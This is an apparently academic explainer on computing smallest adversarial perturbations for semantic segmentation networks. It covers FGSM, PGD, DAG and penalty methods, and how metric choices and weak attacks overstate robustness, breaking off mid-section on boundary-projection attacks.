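# Smallest adversarial perturbations for semantic segmentation networks, and how weak attacks overstate robustness

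## Segmentation networks and adversarial perturbations

Semantic segmentation assigns a class label, such as road, pedestrian or sky, to every pixel of an image. Neural networks now do this for driving systems, medical imaging and remote sensing. Like networks that classify whole images, they are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. These are changes to the image, often too small to see, that someone who knows the network can compute to make most of the labels wrong. The size of the smallest perturbation that works is a natural measure of the network's robustness. Researchers have to search for this perturbation, and a poor search finds a larger one than necessary, which makes the network look more robust than it is.

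### From an image to a label map

An ordinary colour image holds three colour values per pixel, each an integer from 0 to 255. Software divides these by 255 before the network sees them, so the input $x$ is an array of numbers between 0 and 1. For each pixel the network $f$ returns $K$ numbers, one per class. These raw scores are the logits, and the highest one decides the label:

$$\hat{y}_i = \arg\max_{k} f(x)_{k,i}$$

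for pixel $i$. Doing this everywhere gives the label map.

Long, Shelhamer and Darrell (2014), in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, built segmentation networks from existing image classifiers. They removed the final classification layer and rewrote the remaining fully connected layers as convolutions, which apply the same weights at every location and so preserve the layout of the image. They then added a layer that gives 21 class scores at each point of a coarse grid, and interpolated those scores up to full resolution. In one of their networks, each grid point draws on a patch of the image about 400 pixels wide. An attacker who changes one colour value therefore shifts the logits of many pixels at once, perhaps some in the wanted direction and others not.

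Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, a single number that is high when the output is bad. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which converts each pixel's logits into probabilities, takes minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability, and averages the result over pixels.

Most tests use one of two collections of labelled images. Pascal VOC 2012 consists of photographs from Flickr (Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*). It has twenty object classes, such as person, cat, bus and sofa, and everything else counts as "background", so $K = 21$. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2012 (VOC2012) Development Kit* (Everingham and Winn, 2012) lists 1,464 training and 1,449 validation images with pixel labels. A border five pixels wide around each object is marked "void", where the annotators did not try to settle the exact outline,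 and scoring skips those pixels. For the network, background is a class like any other. It covered about three quarters of the labels in the 2011 edition, by Long and colleagues' count.

Cityscapes contains street scenes filmed from a car in 50 cities, mostly German. In *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) split 5,000 of the images, all finely labelled, into 2,975 for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing. Labelling each of these images took more than an hour and a half. The evaluation uses 19 classes, with no background class. Annotators gave a void label to regions they could not identify, and both training and scoring ignore those regions. The images are 2048 by 1024 pixels, so an attack on one of them has to change up to two million labels.

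### Scoring a label map

Pixel accuracy is the share of counted pixels whose label matches the human annotation. It flatters a network whenever one class fills most of the picture, so segmentation papers usually add the mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For each class, take the pixels that the network labelled correctly as that class, and divide by all pixels that either belong to the class or received its label:

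$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ counts the pixels that correctly received the label, $FP$ those that wrongly received it, and $FN$ those that should have received it but did not. The mIoU is the IoU averaged over classes.

Suppose an image has 100 pixels, 90 of road and 10 of pedestrian. On the clean image, the network labels 88 road pixels and 8 pedestrian pixels correctly. It labels the other two road pixels as pedestrian and the other two pedestrian pixels as road.

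| Network output | Pixel accuracy | IoU, road | IoU, pedestrian | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 96% | 88/92 = 95.7% | 8/12 = 66.7% | 81.2% |
| Everything "road" | 90% | 90/100 = 90% | 0/10 = 0% | 45% |
| Everything "pedestrian" | 10% | 0/90 = 0% | 10/100 = 10% | 5% |

An attack that only deletes the pedestrian lowers pixel accuracy by six points and mIoU by more than thirty-six. Real networks show the same kind of gap between the two metrics without any attack. Long and colleagues' best model reached 90.3% pixel accuracy but only 62.7% mIoU on a set of VOC validation images.

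Cordts and colleagues tested a baseline that ignores the image and always outputs the most frequent training label at each position. It scored roughly 10% mIoU on Cityscapes, so a network that an attack has pushed well below 10% is performing worse than this baseline.

Both scores can be computed in more than one way. For mIoU, one can pool the pixels of all test images before computing the score or average it image by image. Researchers searching for the smallest perturbation usually measure success by the attack pixel success rate, the share of counted pixels at which the attack reaches its goal.

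### The size of a perturbation

Write $\delta$ for the perturbation, so that the attacked image is $x + \delta$. Most work on segmentation measures it by the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change made to any single colour value:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j|$$

The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation does not depend on how many values it changes. Changing one value by 3/255 gives the same norm as changing every value by 3/255, so an attacker limited only in ℓ∞ norm has no reason to leave any value unchanged.

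A norm of 1/255 means that no colour value changes by more than one step of an 8-bit image, say from 120 to 121, which is invisible. At 8/255, a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, a change of up to about 3% of the full range in either direction. Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, say that perturbations become visible to the naked eye at about 4/255 and call them conspicuous at 32/255. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, adopt 8/255 as general practice, which is small but not strictly invisible.

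Many of the perturbations in this literature are smaller than 1/255, the step between adjacent 8-bit pixel values. Arnab and colleagues found that even perturbations of 0.25/255 caused errors in every network they tested. A network can process such an input because it computes with fractional numbers, but an 8-bit file cannot store it, and rounding would erase any perturbation whose norm is below half a step. The sizes are better read as measurements of the network's sensitivity to its input than as descriptions of an image someone could send.

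In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the standard argument for why changes this small can matter. They used a single linear unit, which multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If every input moves by $\varepsilon$, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the output rises by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of the weights. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though each input still moves by only $\varepsilon$. A full Cityscapes image has about 6.3 million colour values. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

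On this account, a perturbation does damage because it matches the network. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) tested this with a control in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*. Their perturbations cut one network's mIoU on VOC from 65.49% to 4.09%. When they randomly rearranged the entries of the same perturbations, the network scored 65.47%.

### Computing a perturbation

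Nearly all the attacks discussed here are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker can use only the network's outputs or perturbations computed on another network. White-box access is the sensible assumption for measuring robustness, since the aim is to find the smallest perturbation that works, and an attacker with less information might miss it.

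The attacker also picks a goal. An untargeted attack succeeds at a pixel if the predicted label is wrong in any way, while a targeted attack has to produce a chosen label map. On VOC, the obvious target is background everywhere. Cityscapes has no background class, so Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022), in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, made a generic street scene from the most common training label at each position, then smoothed it. They include targeted attacks because untargeted ones can produce nonsensical label maps, which a later stage of a system might easily reject.

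The basic tool is the gradient. In training, one computes how the loss changes with each weight and moves the weights to lower it. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes how the loss changes with each colour value, and moves the image to raise it. (For a targeted attack, the loss compares the output with the target map, and the image moves so as to lower it.)

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For a small $\delta$ the loss rises by about $\sum_j g_j \delta_j$. If no $\delta_j$ may exceed $\varepsilon$ in size, the largest possible rise comes from moving every value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry. That is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

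$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

FGSM takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Its linear approximation of the loss holds only near $x$, and a step of size $\varepsilon$ may leave the region where it is accurate. FGSM also changes each input value by the full $\varepsilon$ wherever the gradient is nonzero, so it makes no attempt to find a small perturbation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that the method was designed for speed rather than minimal perturbations.

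Projected gradient descent, PGD, replaces the one large step with many small ones and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g^{(t)})\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ returns the result to the allowed set. For the ℓ∞ norm, this means clipping each colour value to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. For example, with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and $\alpha = 2/255$, a colour value that starts at 100 reaches 108 after four upward steps. A fifth step would give 110, but the projection sets it back to 108. If the sign of its gradient then flips, the value moves down to 106, a correction that a single-step method cannot make. A second clip keeps every value between 0 and 255.

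Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave researchers a reason to trust PGD. They restarted it from as many as 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the runs ended at different points but with very similar loss values. They conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better. However, their evidence came from small image classifiers, where each image has only one label to change. In segmentation, where the loss may be averaged over a million pixels, a high loss need not mean that most pixels are wrong, so the conjecture does not automatically extend to this setting.

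The number of steps also matters, and practice has changed a lot. Arnab and colleagues' rule set ten steps for their iterative attacks at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. In *TsallisPGD*, Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026) ran every attack they compared for 300 steps.

### Two questions an attacker can ask

With these tools an attacker can go after either of two quantities, which Halmosi and colleagues set side by side. One is the damage that a given size can do:

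$$\max_{\delta}\; L(f(x+\delta), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

This is a fixed-budget attack. FGSM and PGD are both of this kind, and researchers report the result as the accuracy or mIoU that remains. The other is how small a perturbation suffices:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_\infty \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{the output being wrong enough}$$

This is a minimum-norm attack, and its result is a size, such as 0.5/255.

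Both problems are hard because the loss surface is not convex, so an algorithm can stop at a local optimum when a better one exists elsewhere. If an attack finds a perturbation of size 2/255 that breaks the network, the true minimum is at most 2/255, so a successful attack gives an upper bound on robustness. A failed attack establishes very little, since a better search might have succeeded.

### Training against attacks

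Adversarial training is the main defence. At each update, it perturbs the training images with an attack on the current network and trains on the result, so the adversarial examples change as the weights do. Mądry and colleagues formulated this as a nested optimisation problem in which the attack maximises the loss over $\delta$ and training minimises that maximum over the weights.

*Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of adversarial training on VOC with a perturbation budget of 8/255. An ordinarily trained DeepLabV3, a widely used segmentation network, scored 76.23% mIoU on clean images and 5.50% under twenty steps of PGD. After adversarial training with seven-step PGD, the network scored 65.84% on clean images, 38.01% under ten steps of PGD and 25.13% under twenty. Doubling the number of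 attack steps removed about a third of its apparent robustness, and more steps might lower the score further.

Attacks on segmentation networks date from 2017, when Xie and colleagues published theirs. They mention two other groups working at the same time, both on Cityscapes, one of which found universal perturbations that work across images. Later that year, Arnab and colleagues compared many architectures. Attacks on segmentation are still studied much less than attacks on image classifiers. Rony and colleagues identified only a few attacks designed for segmentation, and Song and colleagues still describe adversarial training for it as underexplored. Memory requirements may be part of the reason. Rony and colleagues report that computing the gradients of one network's logits for a single full-size Cityscapes image takes about 22 GiB. Most early attacks used PGD unchanged from classification,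 and according to Matyasko and colleagues, these attacks' weak results led to a mistaken belief that segmentation networks are inherently more robust than classifiers.

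## The smallest-perturbation problem and how success is counted

Rony and colleagues write the minimum-norm problem for segmentation as

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_\infty \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_k f(x+\delta)_{k,i} \neq y_i \;\text{ for } i = 1,\dots,d, \qquad x+\delta \in [0,1]^{3d}$$

where $d$ is the number of pixels and $y_i$ is the correct label at pixel $i$. Each pixel contributes one condition: the class with the highest logit there must not be the correct one. The last condition keeps every colour value of the perturbed image between 0 and 1. It does not require whole steps of 1/255, which Rony and colleagues list as a limitation of their method.

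For an image classifier, the same problem has a single misclassification condition. In segmentation, each pixel has its own condition, so a 2048 × 1024 Cityscapes image has 2,097,152 of them. They all depend on the same $\delta$, so meeting one can break another. The number of conditions also rules out some attacks built for classifiers. A penalty method, for instance, adds a weighted term to the norm for the unmet condition and searches for a weight that works, which is impractical when there are two million weights to find.

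Each step also takes a lot of memory and time. An attack computes hundreds of gradients, and each one takes about 22 GiB of memory on FCN HRNetV2 W48, a convolutional network, at full Cityscapes resolution. Recent attacks on classifiers take up to a few seconds per image, while Rony and colleagues say attacks on segmentation networks take tens or even hundreds of seconds with larger models. With a limit of 500 iterations per image, their attacks on the Cityscapes validation set took about 24 hours for their largest model. They left out any network that needed more than 40 GB of memory per gradient, so their Cityscapes results do not cover the biggest networks of the time.

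The minimum-norm problem is more general than the fixed-budget one, because solving it also solves the fixed-budget problem at every $\varepsilon$. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) point this out for classifiers in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*. If the smallest working perturbation of an image has norm 0.4/255, an attack exists for every budget from 0.4/255 upwards and for none below.

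### Making the condition differentiable

The arg max returns a class label, which does not vary smoothly with the image. A slight change to a colour value usually leaves the label unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the attacker cannot use it to decide how to change the image.

The obvious replacement is the margin, the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. It is negative exactly when the predicted label is wrong, and it has a usable gradient. However, it depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 1,000 leaves every predicted label the same but also multiplies the margin and its gradient by 1,000.

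Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that the scale of a network's logits can make an attack fail. They ran PGD with the cross-entropy loss on a published classifier of small images. The logits were so far apart that nearly every entry of the gradient was rounded to exactly zero, and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant left the network's decisions unchanged, but the measured robustness then fell sharply under the same attack.

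They proposed a loss that does not depend on scale, the difference of logits ratio. Rony, Granger and colleagues reversed its sign to get DLR⁺, and the segmentation attack applies this at every pixel:

$$\mathrm{DLR}^+(z, y) = \frac{z_y - \max_{k \neq y} z_k}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z$ holds the logits at one pixel, and $\pi_1$ and $\pi_3$ are the classes with the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the margin. The denominator is the gap between the top logit and the third, which is positive unless the top three are tied. Take a pixel whose correct class is road, in a network with three classes:

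| Logits (road, sidewalk, car) | Numerator | Denominator | DLR⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 4, 1 | 2 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 60, 40, 10 (all multiplied by 10) | 20 | 50 | 0.4 |
| 16, 14, 11 (all raised by 10) | 2 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 4, 5, 1 (label now wrong) | −1 | 4 | −0.25 |

Multiplying all the logits by a positive number scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the ratio stays the same. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the ratio either, because the denominator is a difference of logits. Dividing by the top logit alone would still cancel the scaling, but adding a constant would then change the ratio.

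The denominator uses the third-largest logit because, with the second-largest, the ratio would equal exactly 1 at every correctly labelled pixel and its gradient would be zero. With the third, DLR⁺ falls from at most 1 towards 0 as the largest competing logit approaches the correct class's logit. DLR⁺ has no matching lower limit and can drop well below −1 when the correct class's logit is far below the largest ones. Across 43 classifiers, Croce and Hein found that attacks using the plain margin did up to 21% worse than attacks using their ratio, and never more than 5% better.

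The condition at pixel $i$ becomes

$$\mathrm{DLR}^+(f(x+\delta)_i,\, y_i) + c \le 0$$

where $c$ is a small positive constant that excludes ties. Any perturbation that meets this condition at a pixel also meets the original one, so the substitution does not let the attacker count a correct label as a wrong one.

### Counting wrong pixels

Rony and colleagues exclude void pixels with a mask $m$, which is 1 at each labelled pixel and 0 elsewhere. The attack pixel success rate for an untargeted attack is then

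$$\mathrm{APSR} = \frac{\sum_i m_i \,[\arg\max_k f(x+\delta)_{k,i} \neq y_i]}{\sum_i m_i}$$

where the square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. This is the share of the problem's conditions that the perturbation meets, or equivalently one minus the pixel accuracy.

APSR is above zero even without an attack, because networks misclassify some pixels in clean images. The networks that Rony and colleagues attacked have clean pixel accuracies between 94.4% and 96.7%, so 3.3% to 5.6% of pixels count as successes before any attack. *Uncertainty-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* (2023), which uses the same metric, reports values below 6.84% on clean data.

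Requiring every pixel to be wrong would be too strict in practice. Xie and colleagues designed their 2017 attack to stop only when every targeted pixel was misclassified, but on Cityscapes that rarely happens even after hundreds of iterations, and their released code stops at 99%. Rony and colleagues use the same threshold, counting an attack as successful if APSR is at least 99%. They call the threshold arbitrary, but argue that a network that gives mostly wrong labels has failed from a security point of view, regardless of the few remaining pixels.

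Those few pixels can cover a whole pedestrian. One per cent of a Cityscapes image is about 20,970 pixels, and a pedestrian in a box 100 pixels wide and 200 high takes up at most 20,000. An attack can therefore count as a complete success while the network still labels that pedestrian correctly. The figure of 20,970 is an upper limit, because APSR divides by labelled pixels only. If a tenth of the image were void, one per cent would be about 18,870 pixels, too few to cover a pedestrian who filled the whole box.

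Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, define the problem for any threshold $\mu$ as minimising $\|\delta\|_\infty$ subject to a pixel error of at least $\mu$. Lowering $\mu$ cannot raise the true minimum, since every perturbation that makes 99% of the pixels wrong also makes at least 90% of them wrong. They ran their attacks with a target of 99% and reused the same perturbations to report results at lower thresholds. This saves computation, but the figures for lower thresholds are probably looser upper bounds on the true minimum, because the attacks did not search for the smallest perturbation that reaches, for example, 90%.

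Earlier work mostly measured attacks by mIoU. Rony and colleagues give two reasons against this: mIoU is biased towards small regions, and it does not show how well an attack has solved the optimisation problem. Both problems appear in the 100-pixel street scene of the previous section, where labelling everything "road" cut mIoU from 81.2% to 45%. That attack did nearly half the possible damage as measured by mIoU, but its APSR is only 10% because 90 of the 100 pixels still have their correct label.

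APSR can also make an attack look more successful than mIoU does. Suppose an attack on a scene with five classes leaves the one pedestrian perfectly labelled and makes every other pixel wrong, without using the pedestrian label anywhere else. The IoU is 100% for pedestrians and 0% for the other four classes, so the mIoU over the scene's classes is 20%, although APSR may exceed 99%. APSR is the natural choice for comparing solvers because it counts the conditions they are designed to satisfy, but it is a poor guide to what a driving system would still recognise.

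### Targeted goals

In a targeted attack, the condition at each pixel becomes $\arg\max_k f(x+\delta)_{k,i} = t_i$ for a chosen label map $t$, and APSR counts the pixels that match $t$. On VOC, where the target map is all background, a successful attack leaves almost no objects in the output.

For Cityscapes, earlier work erased one class and filled the gap with the nearest remaining labels, but Rony and colleagues saw no general way to choose which class to erase. They instead made a map of the most common labels and smoothed it, because the raw version had much more fine, ragged detail than human annotations. The result contains road, sidewalk, cars, buildings, vegetation, sky and an unlabeled area.

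For a classifier, a targeted attack is never easier than an untargeted one, since any perturbation that produces a chosen wrong class also succeeds as an untargeted attack. This does not hold for segmentation with a fixed target map, where neither attack's minimum perturbation bounds the other's. Where the map agrees with the true label, a targeted attack has to preserve the label that an untargeted attack has to change. On VOC, where about three quarters of the labels are background, an accurate network already matches most of the target. An untargeted attack on the same image has to turn nearly all of that background into objects. In one of Rony and colleagues' examples, the network labels the image as a patchwork of TV monitor, person and chair.

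### Curves, medians and means

An attack returns one number per image, the norm of the smallest successful perturbation it found. To summarise a test set, Rony and colleagues plot the failure rate against perturbation size:

$$F(\varepsilon) = \frac{\text{number of images with no successful perturbation of norm} \le \varepsilon}{\text{number of images}}$$

Among networks tested with the same attack, a curve further to the upper right suggests a more robust network. Stronger attacks on a given network produce curves further to the lower left.

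A whole curve is more informative than a success rate at one $\varepsilon$. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, note that an attack may do well at one budget and poorly at another. Networks can also change rank with the budget, because their curves may cross. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues found that moving $\varepsilon$ away from a standard benchmark's reference value shifted all ten of their ImageNet classifiers by at least two places in the ranking under the ℓ∞ norm.

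Tables of results usually give the median and mean norm, multiplied by 255. This raises the question of what to enter for an image on which the attack failed. Rony and colleagues enter 255/255, the largest norm a perturbation can have. A few failures then dominate the mean while barely touching the median. If an attack finds perturbations of 0.5/255 on 85 images out of 100 and fails on the other 15, its median is 0.5/255 and its mean is

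$$\frac{85 \times 0.5 + 15 \times 255}{100} \approx 38.7$$

in units of 1/255. FMN, a solver adapted from classification, produced almost this pattern on one VOC network, with a median of 0.46 and a mean of 38.34. The mean here mostly reflects how often the attack failed, and no single image need have a norm anywhere near it. When an attack fails on more than half of the images, the median itself becomes 255.

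Halmosi and Jelasity treat failures as having infinite norm. This would make any mean infinite, so they report distributions instead. They also note that a solution may not exist for a given image, although they expect one because the search may use any valid image.

### Why errors go in one direction

Let $r^\star$ be the true smallest norm for an image and $r_A$ the norm that attack $A$ found. A successful attack gives the upper bound

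$$r^\star \le r_A$$

Anyone can check that the perturbation works by running the network on the perturbed image and counting the wrong labels, without knowing how the attack found it.

A failed search gives no such bound. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) reports results for ALMA prox, the minimum-norm attack of Rony and colleagues, on an adversarially trained network. For 77% of the images, the attack found no perturbation within 32/255 that made 99% of the pixels wrong. APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, found one for every image in fewer iterations. Someone who had run only ALMA prox might have concluded that the network withstood perturbations of 32/255 on most images.

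*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) distinguished attacks, which give upper bounds on robustness, from proofs, which give lower bounds, and noted that the upper bound may not be useful if the attacks fail often. A proved lower bound guarantees that robustness never falls below it, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains. If the true minimum is 0.3/255, and one solver finds 0.4/255 while another finds 6/255, both results are valid upper bounds, but the second makes the network look twenty times as robust as it is.

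A larger test set does not reduce this bias. The error $r_A - r^\star$ is zero or positive on every image, so it does not average out as ordinary measurement noise does. The failure curve is also biased, and always lies on or above the true curve. Running a second attack and keeping the smaller perturbation for each image still gives an upper bound, which is at least as tight.

Programming mistakes that weaken an attack's search also make networks look more robust than they are. Cinà and colleagues compared versions of APGD from different software libraries on small-image classifiers. They scored each version by how close it came to the best result from all the attacks they had tested. One library's version scored 90.9%, and another's scored 26%.

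Scionis and colleagues note that an attack may come close to the best known result on one defended network and not on another. Overestimating every network's minimum by the same factor would preserve their ranking, but uneven overestimates can move a defence up the ranking because it makes the search harder, even if the smallest working perturbation is no larger than before.

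## Earlier searches for a small perturbation

Before ALMA prox, the main attack designed for segmentation was Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), which Xie and colleagues published in 2017. The alternative was to adapt an attack designed for classifiers. Rony and colleagues ran DAG and several adapted attacks as baselines. All of these can fool a network, but they tend to find larger perturbations than necessary, for different reasons.

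### Dense Adversary Generation

For each image, Xie and colleagues first draw a random wrong label for every class, so that DAG might push all cat pixels towards "bus" and all sofa pixels towards "person". Each iteration then has three steps:

1. Find the pixels whose labels are still correct.
2. Over those pixels, add up the correct class's logit minus the chosen wrong class's logit, and compute the gradient $g$ of this sum with respect to the image.
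3. Divide the gradient by its largest entry, and take a step of fixed size $\eta$ against it.

The update is

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta - \eta\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_\infty}$$

so every iteration changes at least one colour value by the full $\eta$. Xie and colleagues used a step of 0.5 on the 0–255 scale. The version that Rony and colleagues ran has no random labels. It compares the correct class with whichever other class has the highest logit, so the sum is over the pixels' margins.

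DAG drops a pixel from the sum once its label is wrong, and restores it if a later step makes the label correct again. Nothing in the update reduces the norm of the perturbation. If an early step moved a colour value further than necessary, DAG moves it back only if the gradient of some remaining pixel points that way. Rony and colleagues describe DAG as a form of greedy algorithm that accumulates gradients until it reaches the stopping criterion.

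As published, DAG stops only when every pixel is misclassified or after 200 iterations, while the released code stops when 99% of pixels are misclassified. Xie and colleagues reported that fewer than 1% of images reached the iteration limit, and that the attack took an average of 32 iterations on one of their segmentation networks and 54 on the other. But they used VOC images and, for simplicity, did not attack the background, so DAG had far fewer pixels to change than an attack on a Cityscapes image would.

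The choice of rule affects the norm because the division in step 3 makes the step as large when ten pixels remain as when a million do. Under the all-pixels rule, DAG would keep taking full-sized steps for a few pixels that are hard to change, and 200 steps of 0.5 can add up to a norm of 100/255. Stopping at 99% avoids much of this, but DAG still returns the first perturbation that crosses the threshold without trying to shrink it.

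A small example shows how much the direction of the steps matters. Suppose one pixel is still classified correctly, with a margin of 0.03 that depends on three colour values. The gradient of the margin is (1, 0.5, 0.5), so lowering the first value reduces the margin by the same amount, and lowering either of the others reduces it by half as much. Assume these rates stay constant and the pixel counts as fooled when the margin reaches zero.

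| Movement | Decrease in each value | Decrease in margin | ℓ∞ norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the gradient | 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 (5.1/255) |
| DAG, seven steps of 0.003 | 0.021, 0.0105, 0.0105 | 0.0315 | 0.021 (5.4/255) |
| All three equally | 0.015, 0.015, 0.015 | 0.03 | 0.015 (3.8/255) |

Each DAG step lowers the margin by 0.0045. Six steps leave 0.003 of it, so DAG takes a seventh and stops at a norm of 0.021, which is 40% more than necessary. A smaller $\eta$ could remove only 0.001 of the excess. The other 0.005 arises because DAG moves the second and third values half as far as the first, although moving them as far as the first would not increase the ℓ∞ norm.

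With more inputs, following the raw gradient can increase the size of the perturbation much more. For example, if one colour value has a gradient of 1 and 10,000 others have a gradient of 0.01 each, moving along the gradient needs a maximum norm about 50 times as large as moving all the values equally. A real network's gradient changes along the way, which may reduce or increase this difference.

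Rony and colleagues ran DAG with step sizes $\eta = 0.003$ and $\eta = 0.001$ on the 0–1 scale. The smaller step found smaller perturbations for some images but did not succeed on others within 500 iterations. DAG's advantage is speed, since it stops early. It needed on average 62 gradient computations per image with the larger step and 154 with the smaller one, while most of the other attacks used 500 or more.

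### Binary search around FGSM and PGD

PGD searches for a successful perturbation within a fixed budget $\varepsilon$. Rony and colleagues turned it into a minimum-norm attack with a binary search over $\varepsilon$. They start with the interval from 0 to 1 and run PGD with $\varepsilon$ at the midpoint. If at least 99% of the pixels are misclassified, they continue the search in the lower half, and otherwise in the upper half. After 13 trials the interval is $2^{-13}$ wide, or about 0.03/255.

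They ran this search with two iterative forms of FGSM, one with momentum (a running average of past gradients), and with four variants of PGD. The FGSM attacks took 20 steps per trial. The PGD attacks took 40, either in one run or split into four runs of ten from different starting points, and used either cross-entropy or the DLR loss.

The fine resolution of the search is useful only if every trial's result is correct. A perfect attack that succeeds at 16/255 would also succeed at 32/255, but forty steps of PGD might not, because the attack follows a different path at each budget.

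Suppose the true smallest norm is 0.5/255. The search succeeds at 127.5/255, 63.8/255 and 31.9/255, but at 15.9/255 the inner run gets stuck with 97% of the pixels wrong. The search then proceeds as if no perturbation of that size exists, so its other nine trials fall between 15.9/255 and 31.9/255, and its answer is more than thirty times the true minimum. If the first trial fails, the answer cannot be below 127.5/255. Some of these attacks have medians above that, such as 146/255 for iterative FGSM on one VOC network.

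As with any attack, errors can only make the estimated minimum perturbation too large. Restarting the inner attack from several random points gives it more chances to succeed, but with a fixed number of gradients, each run is shorter. The choice of loss also matters, because cross-entropy can stall while many pixels are still classified correctly. With PGD, the search uses 13 × 40 = 520 gradient computations, close to the number for the other solvers, but many of them are at perturbation budgets far from the minimum.

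### One weight for all pixels

The best-known penalty method for classifiers is the Carlini–Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. To find a small ℓ2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared changes), it minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\max(\text{margin}, 0)$$

where the weight $c$ sets how much a correct label costs relative to the size of the perturbation. If $c$ is too small, the minimum of this function leaves the label correct. If it is too large, the perturbation tends to be larger than it needs to be. The attack therefore starts with a low value such as 0.001, doubles it until the label changes, then refines it by binary search. Every new value of $c$ requires another full optimisation.

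Rony (2023), in *Optimization Problems for Deep Neural Networks*, puts the total at around 10,000 forward and backward passes per image and notes that the best weight depends on both the network and the image. In Rony and colleagues' Cityscapes tests, 500 iterations per image took about a day on the largest network, so 10,000 would take about 20 days.

A segmentation network adds a more basic difficulty, which is that different pixels need different weights. Take a pixel with margin $m$ whose gradient has length $s$, and again treat the margin as linear. The function above reaches its minimum with the label changed only if

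$$c \ge \frac{2m}{s^2}$$

Two pixels with the same margin, one ten times as sensitive as the other, then need weights that differ by a factor of 100. A weight that suits the sensitive pixel leaves the other correctly classified. With a weight large enough for both, a perfect minimiser could still find a good solution, but gradient descent with a limited number of steps has more trouble, because the misclassification terms dominate the gradient and the norm has little influence until nearly all the pixels are wrong. Since the attack only has to fool 99% of the pixels, it should also avoid enlarging the perturbation to fool the hardest ones, which need the largest weight. A separate weight for each pixel would solve this, but there are too many to search for.

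For the ℓ∞ norm there is a further problem, even with one condition. Carlini and Wagner tried plain gradient descent on the ℓ∞ norm plus a penalty and got very poor results. The norm depends only on the largest entry of $\delta$, so its gradient pulls that entry down and ignores another that is almost as large. The second entry then becomes the largest, and the search oscillates between the two. Their remedy was to replace the norm with

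$$\sum_j \max(0, |\delta_j| - \tau)$$

which penalises every entry above a threshold $\tau$. Whenever all the entries are below $\tau$, the attack multiplies $\tau$ by 0.9 and repeats. This handles the norm better, but it adds another loop to the search over $c$.

*Impact of Adversarial Examples on Deep Learning Models for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve, 2019) presents a targeted attack that does not search for a penalty weight. It changes an image of an eye or a skin lesion so that the network outputs the outline from another patient's image. Rony and colleagues describe it as a penalty method with the weight fixed at 1, which leads to large perturbations. The 2019 paper states the problem as minimising the ℓ2 norm, but its printed update has no norm term. Like DAG, the attack sums gradients over the pixels that do not yet have their target label. The step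 size increases as the output approaches the target, to compensate for the shrinking number of pixels in the sum.

Ozbulak and colleagues also found that leaving finished pixels out of the sum cut the average ℓ2 norm on the skin images from 11.76 to 4.11 and raised the overlap with the target outline from 43% to 89%. Adding the changing step size lowered the norm slightly further, to 3.88. The average ℓ∞ norm was still 0.16, or about 41/255, although the attack was not designed to keep that norm small.

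### Projecting onto a decision boundary

DeepFool and the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) also attack classifiers, but do not use a weight. They approximate each logit as a linear function of the image, which makes the boundary between two classes a hyperplane. They then compute the image's distance to each boundary and move the image towards the nearest one. DeepFool repeats this until the label changes. FAB also projects the original image onto the same boundary and steers the search towards that point, which keeps the perturbation small.

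With a single condition, this works very well. In the three-input example, the smallest ℓ∞ distance to the boundary is the margin divided by the sum of the gradient's absolute entries:

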